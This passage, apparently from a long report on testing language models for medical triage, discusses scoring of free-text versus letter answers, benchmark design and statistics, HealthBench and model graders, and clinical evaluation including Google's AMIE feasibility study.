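On the emergency vignettes, every free-text answer that an adjudicator marked as under-triage was scored C. For symptom-only DKA, the typical answer was that this looked like DKA and that the patient should check his glucose and ketones (the acids that build up in DKA), be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. Adjudicators often scored this as C because they were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice.

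The two adjudicators didn't always agree on an answer's main recommendation. Of six free-text answers to the DKA case in its original wording, one adjudicator thought that one recommended the emergency department, and the other thought that five did. The measured under-triage rate for those answers was therefore 83% by the first adjudicator's reading and 17% by the second's.

The scale has no level for "today", so same-day advice has to be rounded down to C or up to D. The direction makes no difference in the 24 of 60 vignettes where both count as correct. When only D is correct, same-day advice rounded down to C counts as a missed emergency.

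This helps explain how free text could raise accuracy in one study and lower it in the other, depending on the cases tested. In the first study's asthma case, the models recommended emergency care outright when they could write freely, so their advice lost no urgency when adjudicators converted it to a letter. The errors came from requiring the models to choose a letter themselves. On the original DKA and asthma vignettes, the models wrote same-day or conditional advice, which became less urgent when an adjudicator converted it to a letter. Requiring a choice made them commit to the emergency department in most cases.

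Asthma is only part of the explanation, though. It accounts for about 1 of the 6.4 points gained in the first study, and the two studies also differed in their models and background instructions.

The models may also have given less urgent advice in free text. Each format produced a separate reply, so the study can't separate a change in advice from a change in scoring. The paper's discussion calls the advice "identical" in the two formats, but the study's design doesn't support that claim. Asking each model to choose a letter for its own free-text answer would be a more direct test.

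Scoring rules can also change measured accuracy when the answers stay the same. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level in 77.3% of its answers to respiratory questions. Its score rose to 88.7% when the researchers also counted answers at other levels they had judged acceptable in advance. Scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 rose by about as much. Even so, the three models under-triaged between 8% and 22% of high-risk cases, so more lenient scoring doesn't eliminate triage errors.

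Software errors can also be mistaken for triage errors. When the Macquarie team added a long instruction to reason like a frontline clinician, their program at first misread answers that contained formatting such as bold type and recorded over-triage that had not occurred. After they fixed the program, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% with the instruction and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%, in a single run.

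### Advice that depends on the patient's next step

Keyword searches suggested that 60% of the 720 free-text answers to patient-style messages made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. About 37% included at least one direct question to the patient.

A one-message test scores the model's first reply as its final decision, and requiring the model to answer with a single letter prevents it from asking questions. The team recommends tests with patient answers scripted in advance, so that models can ask questions before they are scored.

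Conditional advice is only safe if the patient follows it. Someone who stops reading at "get seen today" could delay care by hours, and the Oxford trial showed that people often fail to act on the right information in a chatbot's reply. The study doesn't show how many patients would check their ketones, or what they would do next.

### A clinician's check of the scores

The physician who had reviewed the rewrites also labelled 24 model outputs without seeing the adjudicators' scores. The team had deliberately included many hard cases in this sample. The physician's label matched at least one adjudicator's on 14 of 23 outputs and both adjudicators' on 4.

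The team then returned to 15 contested outputs and asked the physician what the model had literally recommended and, separately, what recommendation would be appropriate. The physician agreed with at least one adjudicator on the literal recommendation every time, but the physician's own choice fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6 of the 15. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about the right answer rather than what the model had said. The physician rated 20 of the 23 outputs as safe and considered C appropriate for the two that came from the symptom-only emergency vignettes.

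This assessment comes from one physician, a co-author of the paper, who looked at a small and unusually difficult sample. The three physicians in the original study had agreed closely and cited clinical guidelines. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay these cases. That claim is easier to accept for a patient with rising carbon dioxide than for one whose message gives only symptoms.

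The symptom-only vignettes omit the full cases' test results but keep the same correct answers. Removing a fact can change the best advice, as with the woman who doesn't mention her knee operation. A patient with known type 1 diabetes would usually have a glucose reading to hand, so leaving it out makes the DKA message less realistic as well as less informative.

### What happens inside three open models

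Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, used the same 60 vignettes and an earlier set of patient-style rewrites to look for the format effect in the hidden states of Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B. They trained linear probes to detect whether emergency care was an accepted answer. The probes took as input first the hidden states on the case text, then the hidden state just before the model began its reply.

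| Model | Accuracy, letter | Accuracy, free text | Probe AUROC on the case, letter / free text | Probe AUROC just before the reply, letter / free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.49 |

Requiring the models to answer with a letter worsened triage for the smallest model and improved it for the other two, although the difference for Qwen could be due to chance. In all three models, the hidden states on the case text contained clear information about urgency.

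The team also used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into thousands of features that respond to particular kinds of text. The medical features they had identified were active on the case text but inactive just before the model chose a letter. At that point, the most active features mostly responded to the answer instructions. The team concludes that the format probably has its effect when a model turns its reading of the case into an answer.

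That is plausible, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. These models read from left to right, and the answer instructions came after the case, so the hidden states on the case text had to be nearly the same in both formats. The urgency signal also faded about as much before a free-text reply as before a letter, so the fading can't explain why the two formats gave different answers. When the team altered the format-related features in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

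Rearranging which letter stood for which level of care raised Gemma 3 4B's average accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, almost as high as in free text. With the original order, the model had often chosen B, a visit within weeks, when the patient needed to be seen within 24 to 48 hours. Its bias toward B disappeared when the options moved, so the letter alone doesn't explain the error. Much of the model's apparent failure came from the combination of these options and this order.

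### Open questions can reveal errors that closed ones hide

Researchers more often worry that fixed answer options make models look too good. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) warn that multiple-choice questions may overstate models' clinical understanding. According to Fraile Navarro and colleagues, models in that work outscored physicians on questions about fictional medicine by exploiting shallow cues.

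A study in *BMJ Open* found more highly problematic answers to open questions than to closed ones. In February 2025, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok both kinds of question about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Closed questions required a predefined response, often with one correct answer, while open ones usually asked for a list, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers and judged 19.6% of them highly problematic. Of those 49 answers, 40 were responses to open questions.

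The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the open and closed questions called for different information. A list also has more opportunities for error than a single answer. If each item had an independent 5% chance of being seriously misleading, a list of five would have about a 23% chance of containing at least one such item.

The researchers also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or advice against medical standards, which they acknowledge may have overstated how often problems occur, so the 19.6% is not an estimate for ordinary health questions. The chatbots tested were also more than a year and a half old by October 2026. But someone who asks a chatbot which alternative cancer treatments work will get a list, and a test made up only of closed questions could miss the dangerous items in it.

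## What a benchmark of robustness to patient language must measure

A team measuring robustness to patient language must first choose messages that isolate the effect of wording and decide what a good reply to each one would be. It must then decide how to record and score the model's advice, which is what the argument over ChatGPT Health was about.

### Paired cases and unedited messages

A benchmark needs each case in at least two wordings, such as a vignette and a patient's message, with the same facts in both. If a model then gives different advice, the cause is either the wording or chance. But rewriting a case can introduce errors. In the experiments described earlier, language models turned a near-faint into a possible one and added textbook terms to a retelling that should have been neutral. Clinicians therefore need to compare both versions of every case for added or lost facts.

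Unedited messages from patients contain odd spellings, digressions and half-remembered drug names that a rewriter might not think to add. But unlike rewritten messages, they have no matching vignette, so a wrong reply could be due to the wording, the illness or a fact the patient left out. If a model does well on rewritten messages and badly on real ones, either the rewrites are too tidy or something other than wording makes the real messages hard.

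A team could also build the pairs in reverse, starting with a real message and having a clinician write the vignette using only facts that the patient gave. The patient's wording would be authentic, and the clinician would have to imitate only exam prose, which is much easier than imitating a patient. Many of these vignettes would be incomplete because the messages would leave out information that a vignette normally includes.

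### Correct answers for incomplete messages

If a benchmark includes the chest-pain message that omits the knee operation, the answer to the full case may no longer apply. Doctors who see only the message should therefore decide what a good reply would be, which in this case would start with a question.

The answer key therefore has to accept "ask" and "cannot tell yet" as correct answers. It should also specify which fact to ask about and what safe advice to give in the meantime. Otherwise, a model could pass by ending every reply with "can you tell me more?" The benchmark also needs complete messages, so that a model loses marks for asking needless questions.

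Current models lose marks on gathering and clarifying information. *InclusionMed* (2026), which audited 388 medical benchmarks and tested 22 models, sorted the scoring criteria of a benchmark built from clinicians' questions into eight kinds. The ten highest-ranked models met a median of 66.1% of the criteria for this skill, weighted by importance. That was the lowest median of the eight kinds, and seven of the ten models did worst on it.

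Clinicians will probably have to pick out the incomplete messages themselves. When Rajkomar and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 label 4,967 health queries, the two models agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a query needed clarification. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here it was only 0.17, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement, because nearly every query got the same label. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label is rare, but this benchmark depends on the rare label, and the models seldom assigned it to the same queries.

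### How equal accuracy can hide changed answers

Suppose a team tests a model once on each wording of 1,000 paired cases and gets these invented results:

| | Right on the patient message | Wrong on the patient message |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the vignette | 700 | 100 |
| Wrong on the vignette | 100 | 100 |

Let n be the number of cases, b the number the model gets right only as a vignette, and c the number it gets right only as a message. The paired gap is the difference in accuracy:

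paired gap = (b − c) / n = (100 − 100) / 1,000 = 0

The model scores 80% on both wordings, so a report of accuracy alone would show no effect. Yet correctness changes in 200 cases:

share of cases where correctness changes = (b + c) / n = 20%

The flip rate counts every change of advice:

flip rate = cases with different advice in the two wordings / n

It is at least 20% here, and it could be higher because the model can also swap one wrong answer for another.

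Even a flip rate of 20% doesn't prove that wording matters. Suppose a model always gets 600 of the cases right and in effect tosses a coin on the other 400, whatever the wording. On average, it would get 100 of those 400 right both times, 100 right only as a vignette, 100 right only as a message, and 100 wrong both times. Adding the 600 gives the table above. A model that always gave the same answer to the same wording, but changed its answer in 200 cases when the wording changed, could produce the same table. Telling the two models apart requires running each wording more than once.

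The team should therefore run each wording several times and subtract the ordinary variation:

excess flip rate = D(vignette, message) − ½ [D(vignette, vignette) + D(message, message)]

D is the chance that two separate replies give different advice. The excess flip rate is zero for the coin-tossing model and 20% for the consistent one.

It matters that the baseline includes reruns of both wordings. The MIT experiment on typos and tone subtracted only the variation on the unaltered text, which can hide a real effect. Say a model tells a patient to stay home in half its replies to the original message and in all its replies to the altered one. Replies to the two versions differ half the time, but so do two replies to the original, and subtracting one from the other gives zero. With both baselines, the excess is 25%. In general, if p is the chance of a given answer to the vignette and q its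 chance in reply to the message, the excess for a case is

½ Σ (p − q)²

where the sum covers all possible answers. This is zero only if the model gives every answer equally often in both wordings.

### McNemar's test and its limits

McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, checks whether accuracy differs between two sets of paired results. It uses only the cases where correctness changed:

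χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If wording had no effect on accuracy, b and c would be roughly equal, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In the example, χ² is zero. If the model had instead got 130 cases right only as vignettes and 70 right only as messages, its accuracy would be 83% on vignettes and 77% on messages. χ² would then be 18, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries.

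The test can't detect changes that cancel out. It gives zero whether there are 100 losses and 100 gains or one of each. A non-significant result also doesn't show that the gap is zero. In the example, the 95% interval for the paired gap runs from about −2.8 to 2.8 points, so a small loss is still possible. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so counting variants of a single vignette, like those in the ChatGPT Health test, as separate cases makes a result look more certain than it is.

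McNemar's test also counts all errors equally. Suppose the 100 lost cases are emergencies that the model now tells to wait, and the 100 gained cases are minor complaints that it used to send to hospital. Reverse the two groups and every figure so far would stay the same, although the second model is much safer. A benchmark therefore needs the direction of error, measured separately for each wording:

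under-triage rate = cases given advice less urgent than any accepted answer / cases where less urgent advice was possible

The over-triage rate is calculated the same way, but it counts advice that is more urgent than the case requires. Subtracting the rate on vignettes from the rate on messages shows whether patient wording makes the advice more or less urgent.

Finally, a good average can hide a group of patients whom the model serves badly. If 900 people get correct advice 83.3% of the time and 100 people who type Nepali in Latin letters get it 50% of the time, overall accuracy is still 80%. The usual remedy is to report accuracy for the worst-served group:

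worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy in any group

The lowest accuracy among patient groups tends to be misleadingly low when the groups are small. With ten groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in each, the lowest score would typically be around 71% by chance alone. The benchmark team should choose the groups in advance, make them large enough, and confirm a bad result on new cases.

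### Lay language in existing benchmarks

Most public test sets of consumer questions already use everyday language. In the six that Rajkomar and colleagues examined, GPT-5.2 and a set of fixed rules classified 93% of the 18,707 queries as using lay wording. But 92% of the queries were single messages, and nearly all of the 1,508 multi-turn conversations came from HealthBench.

The fixed rules account for little of this. Rajkomar and colleagues, who all work for Apple, used them to label 3,271 prompts built from synthetic sleep and fitness data as "lay" and "single-turn". Of the remaining prompts, 91.7% are still labelled "lay" and 90.2% "single-turn".

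"Lay" describes only the vocabulary. Two of the sets consist of questions written like web searches, with a median length of seven or eight words. These questions may contain no medical jargon, but they also don't require a model to sort through a story or notice an operation mentioned within it.

The mix of patients and problems is also narrow:

| Feature | Share of the 18,707 queries |
|---|---|
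| Explicitly about an adult of 65 or over | 4.6% |
| About a child | 6.4% |
| Mentions diabetes | 1.3% |
| Mentions high blood pressure | 0.7% |
| Includes laboratory results | 5.2% |
| Includes text pasted from a medical record | 0.6% |
| Mentions suicidal thoughts | 0.4% |
| Mentions self-harm | 0.2% |

Queries about older adults are even scarcer than the table suggests, because 659 of the 861 came from the synthetic sleep and fitness data. Without those sets, their share is 1.3%. But people often don't give their age, and the study counted those people as adults of unspecified age, so some of them may well be over 65. The shortage of pasted records and crises is harder to dismiss. Of the 73 queries that mentioned suicidal thoughts, 62 were forum posts and only 9 came from the newer sets of conversations and wearable data, although a chatbot would encounter such a crisis in conversation.

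Because of these gaps, a high score provides almost no evidence of how well a model handles the missing cases. A model could handle slang perfectly in short questions about colds and still fail an 80-year-old who pastes in a discharge letter and asks which pills to stop. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps don't show that models do badly on these cases.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

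OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known benchmark of health conversations, in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Language models wrote many of the conversations with guidance from physicians, and others came from people testing models for weaknesses. Some users also seemed to be health professionals rather than patients, and Rajkomar and colleagues excluded 1,308 conversations for that reason.

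The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. Another model then grades the reply against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Each criterion adds points for something useful or subtracts them for something harmful:

score = points from the criteria met / total points available for useful criteria

For the woman with the new knee, a hypothetical rubric might give 10 points for telling her to go to an emergency department now, 5 for mentioning a clot after surgery, and 3 for plain language. A clear reply that explained the risk of a clot but told her to see her own doctor next week would earn 8 of 18 points, or 44%, even though its advice was dangerous. A large penalty for dangerous advice can limit this problem, but the average score still mixes safety with explanation and style.

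HealthBench also has a measure of reliability. The tester runs the same conversation k times and keeps only the lowest score, then averages these over all the conversations:

worst-of-k score = average of min(score 1, score 2, …, score k)

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that scores dropped by a third in the worst case and that models were unreliable at handling emergencies and seeking missing context. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that gives safe advice in 90% of its replies has only an 18.5% chance of doing so 16 times in a row. Worst-of-k scores, which use the worst of k replies, are therefore comparable only for the same k. This scoring would suit patient language well if each reply answered a different wording of the same case instead of the same text.

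### Current scores and a benchmark for clinicians

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores for four versions of the benchmark. Hard is a subset of difficult conversations, Consensus keeps only criteria that physicians had agreed on, and Professional is a newer benchmark of clinicians' questions.

| Version | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
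| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusted these scores for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion:

adjusted score = raw score − penalty × (characters − 2,000) / 500

The penalty is 2.99 points on the main benchmark, and applying it changes the ranking. GPT-5.6 Terra had a higher raw score than Astra, 58.7 against 56.9, but its replies were about 500 characters longer, and its adjusted score of 57.0 was lower than Astra's. OpenAI also had to revise Astra's scores nearly three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the test. A difference of one or two points between models could easily come from choices or errors like these.

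OpenAI believes that the main benchmark is close to a "noise ceiling", where the remaining differences in score no longer reflect differences in quality. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on that version have better predicted gains on OpenAI's internal tests. The Consensus scores offer some support for this ceiling. Models meet about 95% of the criteria that physicians agreed on, so some of the points they lose elsewhere may reflect one physician's preferences. But the consensus criteria could also be easier, and OpenAI hasn't published the internal tests.

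Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) built HealthBench Professional from conversations between physicians and models, about a third of which were deliberate attempts to make a model fail. They selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations, according to *MDIA* (2026). Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on the tasks, while OpenAI's own product for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. *MDIA* warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models also publishes the benchmark.

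A simpler objection to using HealthBench Professional to test patient language is that its users are clinicians. *InclusionMed* has also moved away from patients' questions. It dropped HealthBench because the scores of eight models were too close together, with a standard deviation of no more than 4 points, and none of the five benchmarks it kept is mainly about helping patients. All ten of its top models scored highest on "patient communication", but that label covers clinicians asking for help communicating with patients. Of the 388 benchmarks it considered, only 79 involved more than one round of interaction.

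Testing on patients' questions is still worthwhile when models have similar average scores. Two models could both score 58 while one changes its advice twice as often as the other when the patient writes in lower case. If every model fails on the same emergencies, the scores won't separate the models, but patients and doctors still need to know about the failures.

OpenAI can also check replies to real messages, which outside researchers mostly can't see. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health replies flagged by OpenAI's automated monitors for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. It gives neither the starting rate nor the monitors' error rate, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. A monitor that looks for factual errors could also miss a reply that is accurate but never asks about the knee.

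### Simulated patients in place of people

Simulated patients are cheap and, unlike fixed messages, can answer any question a chatbot asks. But a benchmark based on them would have badly overstated how well the chatbots in the Oxford trial served real users.

Simulated patients can still help find faults. OpenAI uses them to test conversations about mental health and self-harm, with a model playing a difficult user and adapting to each reply. These tests can expose problems that build up over many turns. OpenAI says the failure rates don't represent ordinary use, because it designed the conversations to be hard.

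OpenAI's "safe" score for these conversations is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with its policies, which could hide rare but serious failures. If a chatbot sends 20 messages and one is dangerous, the conversation scores 95%, even though the person may have read the dangerous message. The share of conversations with no unsafe message would be a better summary for patients.

To find out whether a simulation is realistic enough, a team could give the same cases to a sample of people and compare their conversations with the simulated ones. Final accuracy alone isn't enough, because two errors can cancel out. It would also help to measure how much each kind of patient reveals:

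disclosure rate = key facts the patient gives without being asked / key facts in the case

If people mention the operation in 40% of conversations and simulated patients mention it in 90%, the simulation is too easy for the chatbot. The team could then instruct the simulated patients to share less and check the result with new volunteers. It should also check that the chatbots rank in the same order with people as with simulated patients, since a simulation that is equally biased for every chatbot is still useful for choosing between them.

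### Model graders in place of clinicians

Clinicians can't read tens of thousands of replies, so a language model usually does the grading. Small grading errors matter more in a robustness test than in an ordinary one, because each comparison involves two grades. If a grader is wrong about a fraction e of replies at random, two equally good replies will get different grades with probability

2e(1 − e)

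A grader that is right 95% of the time would therefore register a change in 9.5% of cases where nothing had changed. Subtracting the variation between reruns removes these false changes if the same grader scores the reruns, but the resulting estimate still understates the real effect of wording by about 19%.

Grading errors that depend on the wording are worse, because subtraction doesn't remove them. A grader that reads an anxious message may judge the case more or less urgent. The team can prevent this by hiding the patient's message and giving the grader the same neutral summary of the case for both wordings. Clinicians should then regrade a sample of replies to each wording separately, to check that the grader isn't more lenient with one.

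*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, used two graders from different companies for most open-ended tasks to reduce the influence of either one's biases. It also found that grading models can sometimes correct a poor reference answer, which is useful when the grader is right but means the answer key no longer fully determines the score. For HealthBench, it replaced the original grader, GPT-4.1, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with OpenAI's.

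Multiple-choice grading can also be inaccurate. Warner and colleagues noticed that simple scoring programs marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting. Small models and medically trained ones were the most likely to depart from the required format, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer. If a patient's chatty message leads a model to give a chattier reply, a strict program could record the change in style as a medical error.

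A grader may also favour models from its own company. In *InclusionMed*, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, had the highest scores for reasoning, which combined two benchmarks. Both graders were also OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 graded one benchmark, and GPT-6.1 Sol graded the other, including its own replies. The two top scorers may still be the best at reasoning, and regrading the replies with another company's model would help to show whether they are.

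### Public text in the training data

r/AskDocs is public, and companies train models on large parts of the web. A model may therefore have trained on a test message and the doctor's reply, just as it may have memorised exam questions.

In a paired test, memorisation can also distort the measured effect of wording. Suppose a model would get 70% of cases right in either wording without memorisation, but has memorised 10% of the vignettes and answers all of those correctly. If memorisation doesn't help with the patient messages, the model will score 73% on the vignettes and 70% on the messages, and the 3-point gap will look like an effect of patient language. The bias reverses when the patient's version is the public one. If a team turned old forum posts into vignettes, a model that had memorised the posts could show no gap, even if it would do worse on a new message in the same style.

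Keeping a test private helps only if its source is also private. InclusionMed-DxFiles, the private benchmark in *InclusionMed*, adapts its 312 cases from published reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *InclusionMed* removed the diagnoses and any wording that revealed them, but a model trained on the journal could still recognise the cases.

If a model is less accurate on posts written after its training data ends than on earlier ones, it may have memorised the earlier posts, although the later ones might just be harder. The team should turn off web search for this comparison, because a chatbot could otherwise find the later posts online. The safest test material is new, private messages from patients who have agreed to their use.

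### A specification

A team could build a benchmark to this plan:

| Part | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Paired cases | Writes 1,000 cases, including 300 emergencies, as both vignettes and patient messages. Two clinicians check every pair for lost, altered and added facts. |
| Real messages | Collects 500 recent messages with the patients' consent, removes only identifying details, and keeps them private. Doctors who see only the message set the answers. |
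| Incomplete cases | Removes one decisive fact from 300 of the patient messages. Doctors decide what to ask and what to advise in the meantime. |
| Groups | Chooses dialects, languages, scripts and age groups before testing, with at least 200 cases in each. |
| Replies | Lets models answer in free text, runs each wording five times, and scripts the patient's answers to likely questions. |
| Grading | Uses two models from different companies, neither of them under test, and hides the patient's wording. Clinicians regrade a sample from each wording. |
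| Results | Reports the paired gap, flip rate, excess flip rate, under-triage, over-triage and worst-group accuracy, each with an interval. |
| Real users | Gives some of the cases to volunteers and compares their conversations with simulated ones. |
| Renewal | Replaces some cases every year and tests old and new models on the replacements. |

These sizes are rough minimums. With 300 emergencies, an under-triage rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, and with 200 cases in a group, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of about 5.5 points. The paired cases alone require 10,000 replies from each model. A team that can't afford this should reduce the number of cases before it drops the repeat runs or the clinicians' checks, because without those it can't tell an effect of wording from chance or from a change in the facts.

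## How clinical evaluation differs from accuracy testing

An accuracy test measures how often a model's answers match an answer key, while a clinical evaluation measures whether using the system in a particular setting makes people better or worse off. For the woman with the new knee, an accuracy test ends with the model's advice to go to an emergency department. A clinical evaluation also tracks whether she went, whether doctors found the clot in time, and how many people with pulled muscles went to the same emergency department on the chatbot's advice.

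The quantity of interest is a difference between two averages:

effect = average outcome with the system − average outcome without it

A clinical evaluation measures how a system's advice affects an outcome, such as hours until treatment, unnecessary visits or deaths. A benchmark can't estimate this effect, because nobody acts on the advice and there is no comparison group that went without it. A system can therefore score well without benefiting its users. In the Oxford trial, chatbots could name a relevant condition when given the full case, but people who used them did no better than people who relied on their usual sources.

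### Rare emergencies and overall accuracy

In this invented example, a clinic receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 describe emergencies and the rest are routine. A model identifies 95 of the emergencies when tested on tidy rewrites of the messages, but 85 when tested on the patients' own words. In both tests, it classifies 90% of the routine messages correctly.

| | Tidy rewrites | Patients' own words |
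|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognised | 95 | 85 |
| Emergencies missed | 5 | 15 |
| Routine messages classified correctly | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| False alarms | 990 | 990 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.05% | 89.95% |

Missed emergencies triple, while accuracy falls by a tenth of a point. Sensitivity, the share of emergencies that the model recognises, drops from 95% to 85%. Specificity, the share of routine messages that it classifies as routine, stays at 90%. Prevalence, the share of all messages that are emergencies, is 1%. Accuracy combines the three:

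accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Only 1% of the clinic's messages are emergencies, so a ten-point loss in sensitivity lowers overall accuracy by just 0.1 points. That is well within the margin of about 0.6 points expected from chance, and a manager who saw only the overall scores would have no reason to worry. A program that labelled every message routine would score 99% at this clinic and miss all 100 emergencies. In a test set where half the cases were emergencies, the same ten-point loss would lower accuracy from 92.5% to 87.5%.

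The low prevalence of emergencies also makes most alarms false. On the tidy rewrites, the model raises 1,085 alarms, of which only 95 (about 9%) are emergencies. In the test set with equal numbers of emergencies and non-emergencies, 90% of its alarms would be real. A nurse who sees about ten false alarms for every real one may start reading them less carefully, and testing the model alone would not detect this.

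Accuracy also counts every error equally. The costs from the earlier rule for referrals, L for a missed emergency and c for an unnecessary visit, give a better measure:

total harm = L × missed emergencies + c × false alarms

If a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, total harm rises by two-thirds, from 1,490c to 2,490c. The figure of 100 is a judgement about people's lives and a clinic's capacity, so it can't be taken from a dataset.

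### Stages on the way to ordinary use

The easiest step beyond a benchmark is a retrospective test, in which a clinic runs the model on its own old messages and compares the advice with what later happened to each patient. This can reveal trouble with local words, dialects and scripts that a public dataset lacks. Emergencies are rare, so the clinic should collect them from several years of records. Even with 100 emergencies, a measured sensitivity of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The test is still limited because the patients were writing to a clinic rather than a chatbot, and they can't answer the model's follow-up questions.

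In silent running, the model reads live messages and the clinic stores its advice without showing it to anyone. An archive may have lost attachments or merged three short messages that a patient sent in a row, but silent running tests the model on messages as they arrive, including new drug names and current names for this winter's virus. It can't show how patients respond to the model, because they never see its advice.

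Supervised use is the first stage at which patients respond to the chatbot. A clinician watches each conversation, or checks each reply before it goes out, and can step in. The team learns what people say when a chatbot questions them, which questions they misunderstand, and what they mention only at the end. The team doesn't learn whether the same people would have done just as well without the chatbot.

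A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the system or to an alternative, so any initial differences between the groups are due to chance. If the trial is large enough, researchers can also check whether people who write in dialect or have little schooling benefit less than others. But even a trial of several thousand people will include few emergencies, and fewer still that patients describe in any one unusual way.

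Monitoring after release can detect dangers too rare to appear in a trial, such as the model misreading a local expression for chest pain that one patient in 50,000 uses. It can also detect changes in the model and in how people write to it once they are used to it.

Google has roughly followed this order. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) describes simulated consultations with actors, then a supervised study at one hospital, then a planned randomised trial. Google announced in February 2026 that it would run the trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, subject to ethics board approval. The trial is meant to compare the AI with standard clinical practice in online care.

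### Google's chatbot at a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a supervised study with no control group. Google's chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) questioned patients by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The appointments took place between April and November 2025. AMIE took a history, told the patient what it had understood so that the patient could correct it, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

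A physician watched every chat with AMIE live, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm, the chat distressed the patient, or the patient asked. One hundred patients finished a chat, and no physician stopped one. That result is compatible with a true stoppage rate of up to about 3%. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency.

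The supervisors made remarks to three patients. In one case, AMIE had described an operation as upcoming when the patient had already had it. The same mistake could be dangerous for the woman with the new knee. Another remark concerned a possible emergency, which the supervisor ruled out, and the third concerned when to seek emergency care. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports higher numbers from the later version in *The Lancet*, with one hallucination (an invented statement) and five clinical clarifications. The team may have counted more kinds of remark the second time.

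The analysis included the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the appointment, about 7% of the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits in that period. The team excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, anyone whose main language wasn't English, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but about half of the participants were under 50. Supervisors noted that older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines, so the sample included few of the people with the most complicated things to say.

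Two further patients had to leave the study partway through a chat, one because of a pregnancy-related concern and the other because of a mental health concern. In both cases, the recorded reason for the appointment wasn't what the patient wanted to talk about. Exam vignettes and most simulated patients don't include this mismatch.

Three internists reviewed each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit to establish the final diagnosis. That diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, among the first three in 75%, and among the first seven in 90%. However, no test had confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, so the reference diagnosis was largely a clinician's judgement. The clinic's doctors had received AMIE's list before the visit, and it may have influenced some of them. Accuracy was somewhat higher in the 52 unconfirmed cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, though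 the difference could be chance.

Other physicians rated diagnoses and plans from AMIE and the doctors without knowing the source of each. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but considered the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. Finding no significant difference in safety across 98 cases doesn't establish that AMIE's plans were equally safe. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient, look up the medical record and read AMIE's transcript.

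AMIE's apparent confidence rose as a conversation went on, whether or not the correct diagnosis was on its list, so a clinic couldn't use a drop in confidence to identify patients AMIE had misunderstood.

Real patients rated their conversations with AMIE lower than actors had in earlier simulations, and lower than physicians did after reading the transcripts. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Low trust may affect accuracy as well as comfort, because people who don't trust a system may tell it less.

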